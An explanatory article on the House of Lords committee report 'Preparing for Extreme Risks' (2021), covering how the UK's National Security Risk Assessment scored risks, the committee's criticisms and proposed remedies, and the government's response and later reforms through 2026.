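# The House of Lords report "Preparing for Extreme Risks" (2021): national risk assessment and AI

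## The inquiry and the system it examined

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, examines how the British government assesses and plans for national emergencies. The government's system centres on the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified assessment of the most serious threats and hazards facing the country. The committee concluded that the NSRA "is not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". It wanted the government to put less effort into forecasting particular disasters and more into resilience, the ability to withstand, adapt to and recover from a shock, whatever its cause.

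### The committee and its powers

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, appointed the committee on 15 October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its remit was risk assessment and risk planning for "disruptive national hazards". The House reappointed it on 13 May 2021, when a new parliamentary session began.

Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, a Conservative, chaired the committee of twelve. Several members had professional ties to the subject, which they declared at the first hearing, on 25 November 2020 (House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, 2020). Lord Rees of Ludlow had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where Lord Browne of Ladyton was a visiting researcher. Lord Willetts sat on the board of UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder. Lord Clement-Jones was on the advisory board of Airmic,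 an association of insurance and risk managers, and Lord Mair was an emeritus professor of civil engineering. The other members were Baroness McGregor-Smith, Lord O'Shaughnessy, Lord Robertson of Port Ellen, Baroness Symons of Vernham Dean, Viscount Thurso and Lord Triesman. David Alexander, a professor of disaster reduction at University College London, advised them.

The committee issued a call for evidence in December 2020 and received 99 written submissions. By 23 June 2021 it had questioned 85 witnesses in 29 sessions. It started with central government, then examined particular risks as case studies, including artificial intelligence, biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear, oil and gas industries. Later it heard from insurers, military officers, voluntary groups and local emergency planners. The report came out on 3 December 2021 as HL Paper 110.

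A Lords select committee can gather evidence and make recommendations, but it cannot make law, and ministers do not have to follow its recommendations. By convention the government must reply in writing, which it did on 17 March 2022 in HM Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). It accepted many of the recommendations and promised only to consider others. The Lords debated the report on 12 January 2023, as recorded in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). The motion was that the House "takes note" of the report, which commits nobody to anything. The committee had ceased to exist when it published the report, according to its parliamentary page, the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee*.

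Unusually, the government let the members read the less secret of the NSRA's two versions in June 2021. They kept its contents out of the report and used it only to check conclusions they had drawn from the evidence. They also spoke privately with two successive ministers, Penny Mordaunt and Michael Ellis, about possible changes to the assessment.

### Extreme risks, threats and hazards

No single accepted definition of extreme risk existed, so the committee wrote its own. It described extreme risks as high-impact events that would do "widespread damage to many aspects of our society" and undermine the government's strategic aims. These events can occur at global, national or regional level and could cause significant loss of life, loss of value or substantial harm to society. The committee also included chronic risks, which build up over years, such as growing resistance to antibiotics and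 the collapse of ice sheets.

The committee took its distinction between threats and hazards from the government's 2008 risk register, which defined a threat as involving malicious intent, such as a terrorist attack, and a hazard as a natural event, such as a flood. The 2019 NSRA distinguished slightly differently between malicious and non-malicious risks, so industrial accidents could be included in the second group. Because the NSRA covered both kinds of risk, the inquiry went well beyond the "hazards" in its remit.

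### How the government built the 2019 assessment

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat ran the process. This unit of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, prepared for major emergencies and coordinated the response to them. It had previously produced two assessments, one of domestic emergencies over five years and one of wider security risks over twenty. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) explains that the Secretariat merged them in 2019 so that planners could compare a flood with a terrorist attack on one scale. Roger Hargreaves, the Secretariat's director, told the committee that local planners had to deal with the whole "basket of risks" and that two registers with different methods made comparison harder.

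Government departments first scanned their own policy areas for dangers and proposed new risks, giving their reasons and sources. A cross-government steering group under the Secretariat then considered whether each proposed risk had consequences that no other risk already covered. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published a methodology document, apparently the 2019 assessment's own annex, that sets out the entry rules. An accident or natural event generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, there had to be credible evidence that someone had both the intent and the capability to carry it out, and that the country was vulnerable to it. A risk that scored zero on several kinds of harm was unlikely to be included. Hargreaves described a large meteor strike as a borderline case that was clearly serious but was left out in the end because the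 Secretariat could do so little to assess it or plan for it.

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) looked two years ahead. Hargreaves defended this window, saying that a shorter period allowed a more specific account of each risk and that most emergency plans could improve a good deal within two years. He said departments handled long-term problems such as climate change mainly through ordinary policy, while the NSRA dealt with their nearer effects, such as floods and heatwaves.

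Once a risk was included in the assessment, the responsible department wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. This was a planning tool, not a forecast, and the department used its judgement to place it between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Having one such scenario for every risk stopped departments from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The scenario for an influenza pandemic drew on the pandemic of 1918 and had up to half the population falling ill, and the Cabinet Office noted alongside it that significantly worse pandemics were possible. Chronic risks such as modern slavery and child sexual abuse, which happen every day, fitted the format less easily, so departments described an increase over a set period instead of an event.

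In the challenge stage that followed, the Secretariat examined the scenarios. It also convened expert review groups from government, universities and business, which tested the scenarios that cut across departments. These groups covered cyber security, natural hazards, economics and human behaviour, among other subjects. The departments then got their scenarios back and filled in spreadsheets on likelihood and impact, which their chief scientific advisers reviewed. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, then Sir Patrick Vallance, reviewed the whole set with the Deputy National Security Advisers. Committees of officials and ministers gave the final approval.

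The resulting assessment covered about 130 risks, from terrorism and organised crime to animal disease, power failures and conflict overseas. Each had a one-page summary of its scores, the capabilities needed to respond, the likely course of recovery and the main uncertainties.

### Scoring a risk

Every scenario received a likelihood score and an overall impact score, both from 1 to 5, which set its position on the likelihood-impact matrix. For natural events and accidents, departments estimated likelihood mostly from past data and models. For attacks, they combined judgements of the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability into one percentage.

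Impact took more work to assess. Departments rated the scenario from 0 to 5 on many indicators under seven headings: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The Secretariat's scoring tool turned these ratings into the overall score. HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020), the public version of the 2019 assessment, includes a table of the harm typical of each level, part of which is shown below.

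| Impact level | Deaths in the UK | Economic cost | People evacuated over three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | more than 1,000 | more than £10 billion | 100,000 |
| 4 | about 201 to 1,000 | £1 billion to £10 billion | 20,000 |
| 3 | about 41 to 200 | £100 million to £1 billion | 5,000 |
| 2 | about 9 to 40 | £10 million to £100 million | 200 to 1,000 |
| 1 | about 1 to 8 | less than £10 million | 50 |

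(The register letters the levels A to E; the numbers here match the NSRA's.)

In a hypothetical example, a fire at a chemical warehouse on the edge of a city has a reasonable worst case of 120 deaths, £600 million in costs and 5,000 people out of their homes for three days. All three figures belong to level 3. If the other kinds of harm are consistent with that level, and the department's estimate of the annual likelihood falls in the second of the five columns, the fire goes on the matrix at likelihood 2, impact 3. The figures in the table are indications, not criteria, so a real risk could be rated level 3 with one kind of harm well above that level and another well below.

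The committee wrote that each extra point on either scale stands for a tenfold increase. This is correct for cost, where the warehouse fire would reach level 4 at £6 billion, but the bands for deaths rise only about fivefold, so 600 deaths would be enough to reach that level. The committee's account of likelihood, for which it cited private correspondence with the Cabinet Office, also differs from that of HM Government, which described each column of the public matrix as five times as likely as the one before. A risk in column 4 would be a hundred times as likely as the warehouse fire in column 2 on the committee's account, and twenty-five times as likely on the government's. Between the first column and the fifth, the ratio is 10,000 on the committee's account and 625 on the government's. The discrepancy remains unexplained. Both scales are logarithmic on either account, so a short distance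 on the matrix can stand for a very large difference.

The pages of the NSRA that the Covid Inquiry has released include real scores. An influenza-type pandemic had an overall impact of 5, the top level, and its ratings on all the indicators add up to 113 points out of a possible 245. Essential services accounted for 56 of those points, just under half, and according to the summary, staff shortages were expected in every sector. The top level has no upper limit, so this scenario, with a planning figure of 820,000 excess deaths, had the same overall impact score as anything that might kill a few thousand people. A separate entry for an emerging infectious disease, like the SARS outbreak of 2003 or the MERS outbreak in South Korea in 2015, had an overall impact of 3 and 40 points. The Cabinet Office marked that assessment as low-confidence.

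A risk's position on the matrix guided how planners prepared for it. A red risk was likely to need its own plan, while planners could prepare for lesser risks through their common consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. For this purpose, the Secretariat drew up planning assumptions, which set out the largest effect of each kind to expect from any risk in the assessment. The figure of 820,000 deaths is one of these assumptions. The scores covered only single events, but each risk's summary also listed linked and compound risks. Linked risks share a cause or set one another off, as storms and river flooding do. Compound risks have no common cause, but one makes the other worse, as heavy snow would worsen a fuel shortage.

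The Cabinet Office warned readers of the 2019 assessment not to decide how to respond to a risk from its position or colour on the matrix alone. It noted that malicious risks tended to appear towards the more likely side, although confidence in those estimates was typically lower.

### Who could read it, and who had to act

The NSRA had two versions, one classified Official-Sensitive and the other Secret. The committee and Local Resilience Forums saw the Official-Sensitive version. The forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that plan for emergencies in each area, used it to write their own risk assessments.

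Everyone else had the National Risk Register (NRR), which the government published after each NSRA. The edition of 18 December 2020 was about 140 pages long and was meant for emergency planners, businesses and the public, with advice on how households could prepare. Hargreaves told the committee that the overwhelming majority of the 130 risks appeared in it in some form. The government plotted them on the register's matrix in 38 groups rather than individually, partly because some were sensitive, and placed each group at the average position of its risks. The matrix did not include COVID-19 because the government left out risks that were already happening.

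Each risk had a Lead Government Department, a single ministry responsible for acting on it. The health department led on pandemics, for example, and its Secretary of State had to ensure that plans existed to prevent a pandemic, reduce its harm or respond to it. The lead department was supposed to involve every other department with an interest, such as transport or business, and the Secretariat arbitrated when they disagreed. After the assessment was complete, ministers decided how much to spend on preparing for each risk, and departments could cite the NSRA when they bid to the Treasury for funds.

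The Secretariat ran exercises and training, and it could press a department whose planning looked weak, if necessary with the Prime Minister's authority. It had no power to formally audit a department's preparations or to interrogate its plans. Hargreaves told the committee that the approach was "carrot rather than stick". Secretaries of State answered for their plans to the Cabinet Office and, the committee added, "arguably, the Prime Minister".

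## The committee's case against the National Security Risk Assessment

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning concluded that the likelihood-impact matrix could mislead planners and ministers and give them false confidence. It argued that many likelihoods could not be estimated precisely, that impact scores combined very different harms, and that secrecy excluded people who might have spotted mistakes. It added that even where an assessment was sound, nobody formally audited the responsible department's preparations, and the Treasury's approach to spending discouraged the department from paying for them.

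### The two-year window

Sir Patrick Vallance, who helped approve the assessment as Government Chief Scientific Adviser, criticised its time horizon. "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer," he told the committee.

Suppose a disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening in any one year. The chance of at least one such disaster in *n* years is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 1% over two years, 2.5% over five and 7% over fifteen. A minister who sees only the two-year figure can easily justify spending the money elsewhere.

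The complaint has less force if every risk stays constant, because a longer window would then raise all the small percentages by roughly the same factor and leave their order unchanged. The order changes when some risks grow faster than others, and the committee thought two-year assessments of fast-changing risks would soon be out of date. The window also matters when buying things that last for years. Lord Rees made this point to Roger Hargreaves of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, using the example of protective clothing, which the country lacked when Covid-19 arrived. He said that even if the yearly chance of a pandemic was below 5%, it made sense to keep a stock that would survive for ten or twenty years. At exactly 5% a year, the chance of needing the stock within ten years is about 40%.

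Hargreaves argued that a short window allowed a more detailed account of each risk. He also told the committee that departments received information about longer trends and could plan further ahead if they chose, as they did with stockpiles of flood equipment. But he conceded that short windows suited malicious threats best, that longer ones mattered more for hazards, and that two years was a compromise. Having to compromise was a drawback of the 2019 merger, which ended the separate five-year assessment of domestic emergencies.

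Some witnesses wanted to replace fixed editions with a "live" document that officials would update continually. Professor Gideon Henderson, chief scientific adviser at the environment department, agreed that officials should watch risks all the time but argued that a regular deadline forces them to stop, look at the whole list and act.

### Uncertain likelihoods

Many risks, especially malicious ones, have no statistics from which to calculate a likelihood. The committee wrote that the uncertainty can span at least a factor of ten. That is a whole column of the matrix on the committee's scale, where each column covers a tenfold range, and nearly a column and a half on the government's, where each covers a fivefold range. Vallance added that officials calculate the likelihood of threats and hazards in different ways, which could skew planning and funding. Like the Cabinet Office, he warned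 decision-makers against reading a risk's priority directly from the matrix.

An error in the likelihood score alone can change which of two risks should rank higher. With the committee's tenfold steps for both scales, a disaster scored at likelihood 1 and impact 5 has the same expected loss (probability multiplied by damage) as a lesser emergency scored at 3 and 3, which is a hundred times as likely but does a hundredth of the damage. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £50 billion and a 1 in 100 chance of losing £500 million both have an expected loss of £5 million. If the experts have underestimated the disaster's likelihood by a factor of ten, its expected loss is really £50 million and it should rank well above the emergency. With the government's fivefold steps for likelihood, the disaster would have four times the emergency's expected loss even without such an error.

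Dr Piers Millett of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought that people focused too much on likelihood and forgot that some very rare events are too damaging to ignore. Relying on past experience can also keep a risk off the list. The 2008 and 2010 risk registers did not mention volcanoes, though Iceland's erupt often. Eyjafjallajökull then erupted there in 2010, and its ash closed 300 airports and cost airlines $1.7 billion. The committee noted that the register had since included volcanoes but still concentrated on Icelandic ones. Hargreaves accepted the danger of "fighting the last war" and said the Secretariat guarded against it by looking at trends and consulting academics as well as using historical data.

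### Averages, single scenarios and separate risks

Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, objected to the impact score. He said an average across several kinds of harm was not meaningful, and he wanted the government to publish the effects separately.

An average can hide one extreme harm among several small ones. In a made-up example, disaster A scores 5 for human welfare, which could mean more than a thousand deaths, and 1 under each of the other six headings. Disaster B scores 2 under all seven. The averages are about 1.6 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks higher even though only A kills on a large scale.

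The real calculation was probably less crude. The influenza pandemic's 113 points in the 2019 assessment average only about 2.3 out of 5 per indicator, yet its overall impact was 5, so the Secretariat's tool must have rescaled the ratings in some way. Beddington's objection still applies, because in any single total a low rating for one harm can offset a high rating for another.

The assessment also lost information by using only one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. Beddington saw "enormous variation" between the most probable case, the reasonable worst case and the very worst. He, Vallance and another former chief scientific adviser, Sir Mark Walport, all suggested using several scenarios. Dr David Blagden, a lecturer in international security at Exeter, gave the example of terrorism, which ranges from the murder of one soldier, Lee Rigby, to a nuclear attack many times worse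 than 9/11. A single scenario is bound to be a poor guide to most of that range.

Scoring each risk separately also understated how far damage can spread. Professor Jim Hall of Oxford said his team had simulated failures in the electricity system, and in 40% of the tests the failure spread to other infrastructure that depended on electricity. A related study for the Environment Agency found that 15% of homes in the country are at risk of flooding, while 60% depend on infrastructure that is at risk of flooding. A department that counts only the homes at risk of flooding will miss most of the households that could lose a service.

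Ian Lisk chaired the Natural Hazards Partnership, a consortium of public bodies that reviews parts of the NSRA. He replied that no country had solved this problem. His point weakens any suggestion that Britain was unusually negligent, but Hall's models show that some progress was already possible, at least for infrastructure.

### Secrecy

Outsiders could have helped correct many of these faults if they had been able to see how the assessment was made. Even the membership of the nine expert review groups was not readily available. Lisk said that some of the agencies in his partnership lacked the security clearance for a full review. Local Resilience Forums complained that departments asked them to plan without giving them the information they needed. Leigh Pomlett, speaking for the supply chain industry, had not known that a government risk register existed.

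The committee read the Official-Sensitive version and said that much of it did not need to be secret. Hargreaves largely accepted the case for more outside challenge, calling it "probably our highest priority for the next round". He acknowledged that officials who convene a group of experts may pick people they know or agree with. But he did not want to "open the floodgates" to everyone with an opinion on one of 130 risks.

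Publication also has drawbacks, which Blagden had studied in a 2018 paper, *The Flawed Promise of National Security Risk Assessment*. He told the committee that officials who fear being proved wrong in public add risks to the list or widen its categories, and avoid naming hostile states. He counted 15 categories in the 2010 assessment, 20 in 2015 and 38 in the 2020 register. One of the 2015 categories, "instability overseas", is so broad that almost nothing could prove it wrong. Blagden still opposed a return to secrecy, but his evidence suggests that publishing more of the NSRA would both bring in useful criticism and give its compilers more reason to hedge.

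### No audit and little reason to spend

A risk assessment is useful only if people act on it. Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, described a "woeful lack of scrutiny and accountability" in preparedness. She told the committee that departments had planned far too little for risks that belonged to other ministries, and that the Department for Education, for example, had no specific policy for a pandemic. The committee agreed with her that Parliament had also neglected the subject.

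Suzanne Raine, who ran the government's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre from 2015 to 2017, doubted that Britain had a national security risk assessment system at all. She meant a system that constantly monitors risks and gives a formal warning whenever one rises or falls. Terrorism had one, because her old centre received all the available information and somebody had to respond when it raised the alarm. For many other security risks, she said, officials wrote papers and sent them to one another. She called risk management across government "loose and unstructured" at another hearing in 2021, recorded in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *National security machinery* (2021).

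The committee was equally critical of the Treasury. Under the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising projects, officials give a future benefit less weight than the same benefit today. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, said this kind of accounting was "not suited to insurance risk". Discounting cannot fully explain why governments prepare too little, because a sudden disaster might come next year as easily as in fifteen years. Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter and Dr Alexandra Freeman of Cambridge gave a political reason, which is that any one disaster will probably not happen during a given government's term, so ministers who prepare for it are unlikely to see a benefit and may look wasteful.

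According to research the committee cited, the benefits of reducing disaster risk average about four times the costs. This is a fair argument for spending more on prevention in general, but it gives little guidance on which precautions against very rare events are worth buying. Working that out would require the likelihoods that the committee considered unreliable.

### Covid-19 as the test case

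The 2017 National Risk Register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for emerging infectious diseases, which included new coronaviruses. The Cabinet Office rated both 4 out of 5 for likelihood. It expected that pandemic influenza could make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It expected a new infectious disease to cause symptoms in several thousand people and kill up to 100. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19, which is more than 1,600 times the upper estimate for a new disease and well within the range for influenza.

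Hargreaves said that the country had ended up "between those two risks". Officials expected outbreaks of diseases like SARS and MERS to die out on their own, as earlier ones had. The influenza plans assumed that people with symptoms would spread the virus and that a vaccine would arrive within four to six months. Covid-19 also spread through people without symptoms, and the plans had never included lockdowns or border closures. Hargreaves added that no significant minority of experts had been warning about coronaviruses in particular. Yet in 2016 health officials had rehearsed a large outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in Exercise Alice. The exercise left them with questions about quarantine, protective equipment and community sampling, all of which came up again in 2020.

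The "100 fatalities" figure is strong evidence against writing a single scenario for each risk. If the health department had also been required to describe a severe version of a new disease, it would have had to consider what would happen if one spread as widely as influenza. The 2019 assessment did not correct the problem and still rated the new disease at impact 3, though with low confidence.

Covid-19 is much weaker evidence against the two-year window, because the likelihoods in the 2017 register covered five years, the period the committee later recommended. The pandemic also doesn't show that the likelihood scores were wrong, since a score of 4 out of 5 was already high and one event cannot settle whether a probability was well judged.

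The government had also treated pandemic influenza as a top-tier risk since 2010. In 2016 it tested its plans in Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic, and found that they were "currently not sufficient" for a severe one. Dr Karen Reddin, who took part, told the committee that there was a lack of will to act on the lessons while the EU referendum and Brexit competed for attention. The assessment was therefore broadly right about the pandemic that officials expected, but the follow-up failed. This supports the committee's complaints about audit and spending more than those about scoring.

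### The remedies

The committee wanted the assessment, still compiled by the Secretariat, to become a "National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment" linked directly to emergency plans, exercises and the capabilities needed to respond. It would cover five years, and officials would reassess every risk annually and fast-changing ones more often. Risks that were chronic, unlikely, unpredictable in timing or among the most significant would also get a 15-year assessment. Risks that could take several forms would have several scenarios, and some scenarios would show how a failure could spread through other systems.

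Most planning would start from consequences that different risks share, with a shorter list of very severe risks that need their own plans. Dr Simon Harwood of Cranfield University gave the example of satellite navigation, which a hostile state's weapon or a solar storm could knock out. Either event would cut off the timing signals that cash machines and the stock exchange rely on, so one plan could cover much of the response. The NSRA's planning assumptions already worked this way, and the committee wanted to build on them. Hargreaves had pointed out in his evidence that planners find it hard to change course when events differ from a very specific plan, but respond too slowly if the plan is very general.

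The committee also asked for a second matrix, alongside the existing one, showing how much damage an event could do and how vulnerable the country is to it. Officials can study both without knowing how likely the event is. They would still need the existing matrix to choose between a common danger and a very rare one.

The committee wanted the assessment to group risks by how the government should manage them, using a scheme devised by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. He rates each risk on nine properties, including uncertainty, how long the damage lasts and whether it is reversible, and places the risk in one of six classes with names from Greek mythology. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of the scheme.

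| Renn's class | Distinguishing features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Damocles | High impact, low probability | Nuclear energy, large chemical plants |
| Cyclops | High impact, very uncertain likelihood | Floods, earthquakes |
| Pythia | Impact and likelihood both very uncertain | Human intervention in ecosystems |
| Pandora's box | Both uncertain; damage lasting, widespread and irreversible | Organic pollutants |
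| Cassandra | Both high and fairly well known, but the damage comes late, so few people worry | Climate change |
| Medusa | Both low, with a wide gap between public and expert opinion | Mobile phones and electromagnetic fields |

Renn's classes make uncertainty easier to see only if the officials classifying a risk admit that they are uncertain. A new infectious disease might have gone into the Pythia class, which would have shown readers that the figure of 100 deaths was unreliable. But officials who were sure that such diseases stop spreading on their own might well have put it in another class.

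The committee wanted a "presumption of publication", under which the government would release everything in the Official-Sensitive version unless doing so would directly endanger national security. It also wanted ministers to restore the National Security Council's subcommittee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies, or set up an equivalent cabinet committee, before the next assessment. The subcommittee had stopped work in July 2019.

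The largest institutional change would be an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. It would set standards, audit departments, commission research and keep a digital library of lessons from exercises and emergencies. A standing council of experts would challenge it. Some witnesses preferred a minister for resilience. Letwin argued that such a minister would be "starved of funds" and would never have the rank to make the Chancellor and the Prime Minister pay for something that was not happening.

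The new office would have no budget for preparedness across government, so the committee also recommended a flexible target for resilience spending, based on the capabilities and precautions that the office identified, but gave no figure. Beddington had suggested matching resources to a risk's position on the matrix, but the budget would then have reflected the matrix's errors.

### A shorter document with more in it

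The committee said that the NSRA was too long to be useful, that it grew with every edition, and that its compilers' attempt to be exhaustive had hampered its use in planning. In the next paragraph, the committee asked for extra scenarios, a second matrix, 15-year assessments, links to plans and precautions, and a note of the data that responders would need for each risk. If half of the 130 or so risks needed three scenarios instead of one, the number of scenarios would double to about 260.

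The committee proposed replacing the PDF with a web portal where readers could see a short summary, move to related risks and open the underlying data. Together with the shorter list of severe risks, this would solve the problem for a local planner who needs three pages out of several hundred. It would not help the officials who write the material, and annual reassessment would make them do so twice as often as before. The Secretariat had a core staff of about 150. Professor Brooke Rogers of King's College London told the committee that emergency planning was often just one part of a departmental official's job. The committee called for more training and better career paths for these officials, but it did not estimate how many more of them the new assessment would need.

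## The government's reply and what has changed since

The government told the committee on 17 March 2022 that it agreed with "the spirit" of the report. It accepted nine of the 30 recommendations, agreed with 18 "in principle" and rejected two. It postponed the remaining one, to rename the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, until an internal review of crisis management had finished.

Ministers rejected the committee's proposal to require critical infrastructure operators by law to publish audited plans for keeping their services running. They said that departments already worked closely with the operators and that publishing such plans could create a security risk. They also declined, without giving a reason, to pay volunteers for workdays missed while helping in an emergency.

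The eighteen agreements in principle ranged from near-acceptance to near-refusal. The government responded to the committee's main proposals as follows.

| Proposal | Answer in March 2022 | Terms and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet subcommittee on resilience | Accepted | Ministers said they had already set one up, called National Security Ministers |
| Independent office and Chief Risk Officer | Agreed in principle, decision postponed | They wanted to see the crisis review and the Covid-19 Inquiry first, and feared weakening departments' own accountability |
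| Spending target for resilience | Agreed with "the principle of investing in resilience" | No target; a future resilience strategy would look at funding |
| Five-year and 15-year assessments | Partly accepted | Up to five years where appropriate; malicious risks were too uncertain beyond two; no mention of 15 |
| Several scenarios for a risk | Accepted with conditions | Only where they would reduce uncertainty and call for a different response |
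| Impact-vulnerability matrix | To be considered | The next assessment would show more clearly how it allowed for vulnerability |
| Presumption of publication | Agreed in principle | The government would share as much as possible |
| Yearly debate in both Houses | Accepted | Ministers also said they would welcome a new joint committee |

The committee wanted officials to publish information by default. The government "agreed in principle" but made a weaker commitment. It promised information to everyone who needs it "for awareness or action", which leaves officials to decide who needs it.

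The government also said that it had already identified many of the improvements through its own reviews. Lord Robertson, a committee member and former Defence Secretary, later told the House of Lords that neither the ministers nor the officials who gave evidence had given that impression. The timing partly supports the government's claim. It had commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the NSRA's method, and the Academy reported in September 2021, three months before the committee did. Several hundred people inside and outside government contributed to the wider review. It is therefore hard to say which later changes the committee caused.

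### The debate of January 2023

When the Lords debated the report on 12 January 2023, Lord Arbuthnot called the government's response positive and said the two refusals were not central to the report. He preferred to judge ministers by the UK Government Resilience Framework, a plan running to 2030 that they had published the month before. It promised a head of resilience, an annual statement to Parliament, a national programme of exercises and a UK Resilience Academy, built from the existing Emergency Planning College. The Cabinet Office also split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's work between a resilience directorate, which plans ahead, and a unit that responds to crises.

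Arbuthnot thought the framework "a good start" but "shy" about independent challenge. He also disliked a sentence saying the Treasury would "continue" to make sure investments were good value for money, because he thought the Treasury's existing approach was the problem. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks, similarly called the framework a promising step that fell short of the fundamental change it wanted.

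In the Lords chamber, Lord Berkeley paraphrased the government's answers as a promise to talk a bit more and "not do a great deal". Baroness Brinton, for the Liberal Democrats, said that agreeing with the principle of a recommendation would allow ministers to dilute it.

Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that "nearly all the recommendations were accepted in whole or in part". This is true of the 30 recommendations as a whole if agreement in principle counts as partial acceptance, which brings the total to 27. But it describes the eight proposals in the table poorly. The government had accepted two outright and two with limits, and for the other four it had endorsed an aim or promised to consider the proposal. In the same speech, Neville-Rolfe said that ministers had chosen not to create a new body.

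In March 2022, ministers described the subcommittee as newly established, but ten months and two changes of prime minister later, Neville-Rolfe said that ministers were "establishing" one. Lord Browne asked how the government would protect it from being abolished, as its predecessor had been shortly before Covid-19 arrived, but he did not get a direct answer.

### How the assessment changed

The government finished a new classified NSRA in 2022. The public register that followed in August 2023 used the timescales ministers had proposed, giving likelihoods over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for malicious risks. It also described how each scenario might vary, which partly meets the committee's request for several scenarios.

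Since the review, officials have treated chronic risks separately, using a method designed for them. The UK government published the first public Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025. This partly meets the committee's request for a longer view. But the committee also wanted 15-year assessments of unlikely, unpredictable and very severe risks, some of which, such as pandemics and solar storms, are not chronic. When Lord Clement-Jones asked in the debate whether the NSRA would look beyond five years, Neville-Rolfe said the main focus was the next five and offered to discuss it later.

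The government had also promised a "live" assessment that officials would update continually, starting with the risks that most needed it. The public can see only the registers, though these now come out more often. The 2023 edition appeared more than two and a half years after the 2020 one, while the next two, in January 2025 and July 2026, each followed after about a year and a half.

There is no sign of the second matrix. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* still assesses the "likelihood and potential impact" of risks, the two measures on the old grid. To address vulnerability, the government set an objective in its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 to assess the country's resilience continuously, and said it would put vulnerable people at the centre of risk assessment. That should help planners to see who would suffer most in a flood or a power cut, but it doesn't rank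 risks by how exposed the country is to each, which was the purpose of the committee's matrix.

Arbuthnot also said the government used to treat a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 as a one-in-100-year event, then changed this to one in 200 because none had occurred for more than a century. He called this "an odd approach to probability", but it is more defensible than he suggested. The chance of a 150-year gap is about 22% if such storms come once a century on average, and about 47% if they come once every two centuries. A long quiet period is therefore modest evidence for the lower rate, though far too weak to settle the matter. Arbuthnot made a stronger point when he said the question to ask about such an event is whether the country would want to survive it.

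The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Baroness Hallett, supported the committee's case against relying on single scenarios in its first report, published in July 2024. It found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, having relied too heavily on one influenza scenario. It recommended assessing a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, as well as long-term risks, how risks combine, and the effects on vulnerable people. These findings concern assessments made before 2020, so they confirm the committee's criticism of the earlier method but don't show whether the revised one works.

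Planning for failures that spread from one system to another has probably changed least. Lord Mair, the engineer on the committee, described how Storm Desmond flooded Lancaster in 2015 and cut off electricity to 61,000 properties. Phones and the internet failed too. The hospital had generators and fuel for 14 days, but many people turned first to its emergency department because they could no longer reach a GP, a pharmacy or the 111 helpline. Nursing homes had no generators. In 2022 the government promised exercises to explore such links between risks. Yet in November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* described most resilience plans as largely out of date because they dealt with one emergency at a time rather than several that happen together or trigger one another.

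### Who should judge preparedness

The two sides still disagree about whether the body that judges the government's preparations must be outside government. The government's best argument is that a minister should answer for how well their department prepares for a risk, because the department has the money, staff and legal powers to do it. If an outside office set the standards and inspected the plans, a minister could treat a good inspection as sufficient, or blame the inspectors after a disaster. Neville-Rolfe added that Parliament's existing committees were the most effective way to hold departments to account.

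Lord Rees and Lord Browne answered with examples of bodies that judge ministers' work without taking it over. The Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament on progress in cutting emissions. The Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official economic forecasts and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own borrowing and debt targets. Ministers still decide climate policy and the budget. The proposed Office for Preparedness and Resilience would similarly have audited departments while leaving them in charge of their plans. The government's objection would be stronger against an office that managed the risks itself.

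An independent auditor could expose failures, however, without anyone in power acting on them. Berkeley wanted something like the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, a government unit that publishes traffic-light ratings of large public projects. But he also told the House that a new communications network for the emergency services had been on the authority's list for nine years and still did not work, and he wondered who in government took any notice of the ratings.

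Hallett, who chaired one of the two inquiries that ministers had been waiting for in 2022, agreed with the committee. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, she called the creation of an independent statutory body the most important of her ten recommendations. The body would advise the government on its planning for civil emergencies and recommend improvements. In January 2025, ministers accepted that independent advice and assessment were essential, but they did not commit themselves to a statutory body.

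The government has since offered scrutiny by the UK Resilience Academy as a substitute. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, whose members include Arbuthnot, reported that it was unclear how far this scrutiny would reach or how effective it would be. The government's reply, which the committee published in June, said the academy would convene several panels of experts a year. Each panel will examine the country's preparations for a major emergency by reading documents and interviewing officials, then advise the Cabinet Office and the Lead Government Department on improvements.

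This is a real concession, because in 2021 nobody formally examined a department's plans in this way. The panels are still much weaker than the office the committee wanted. The academy works to the government's instructions, and the government did not promise in its reply that Parliament or the public would see the findings. If a panel criticised a department's plans, it would have to rely on that department to act.

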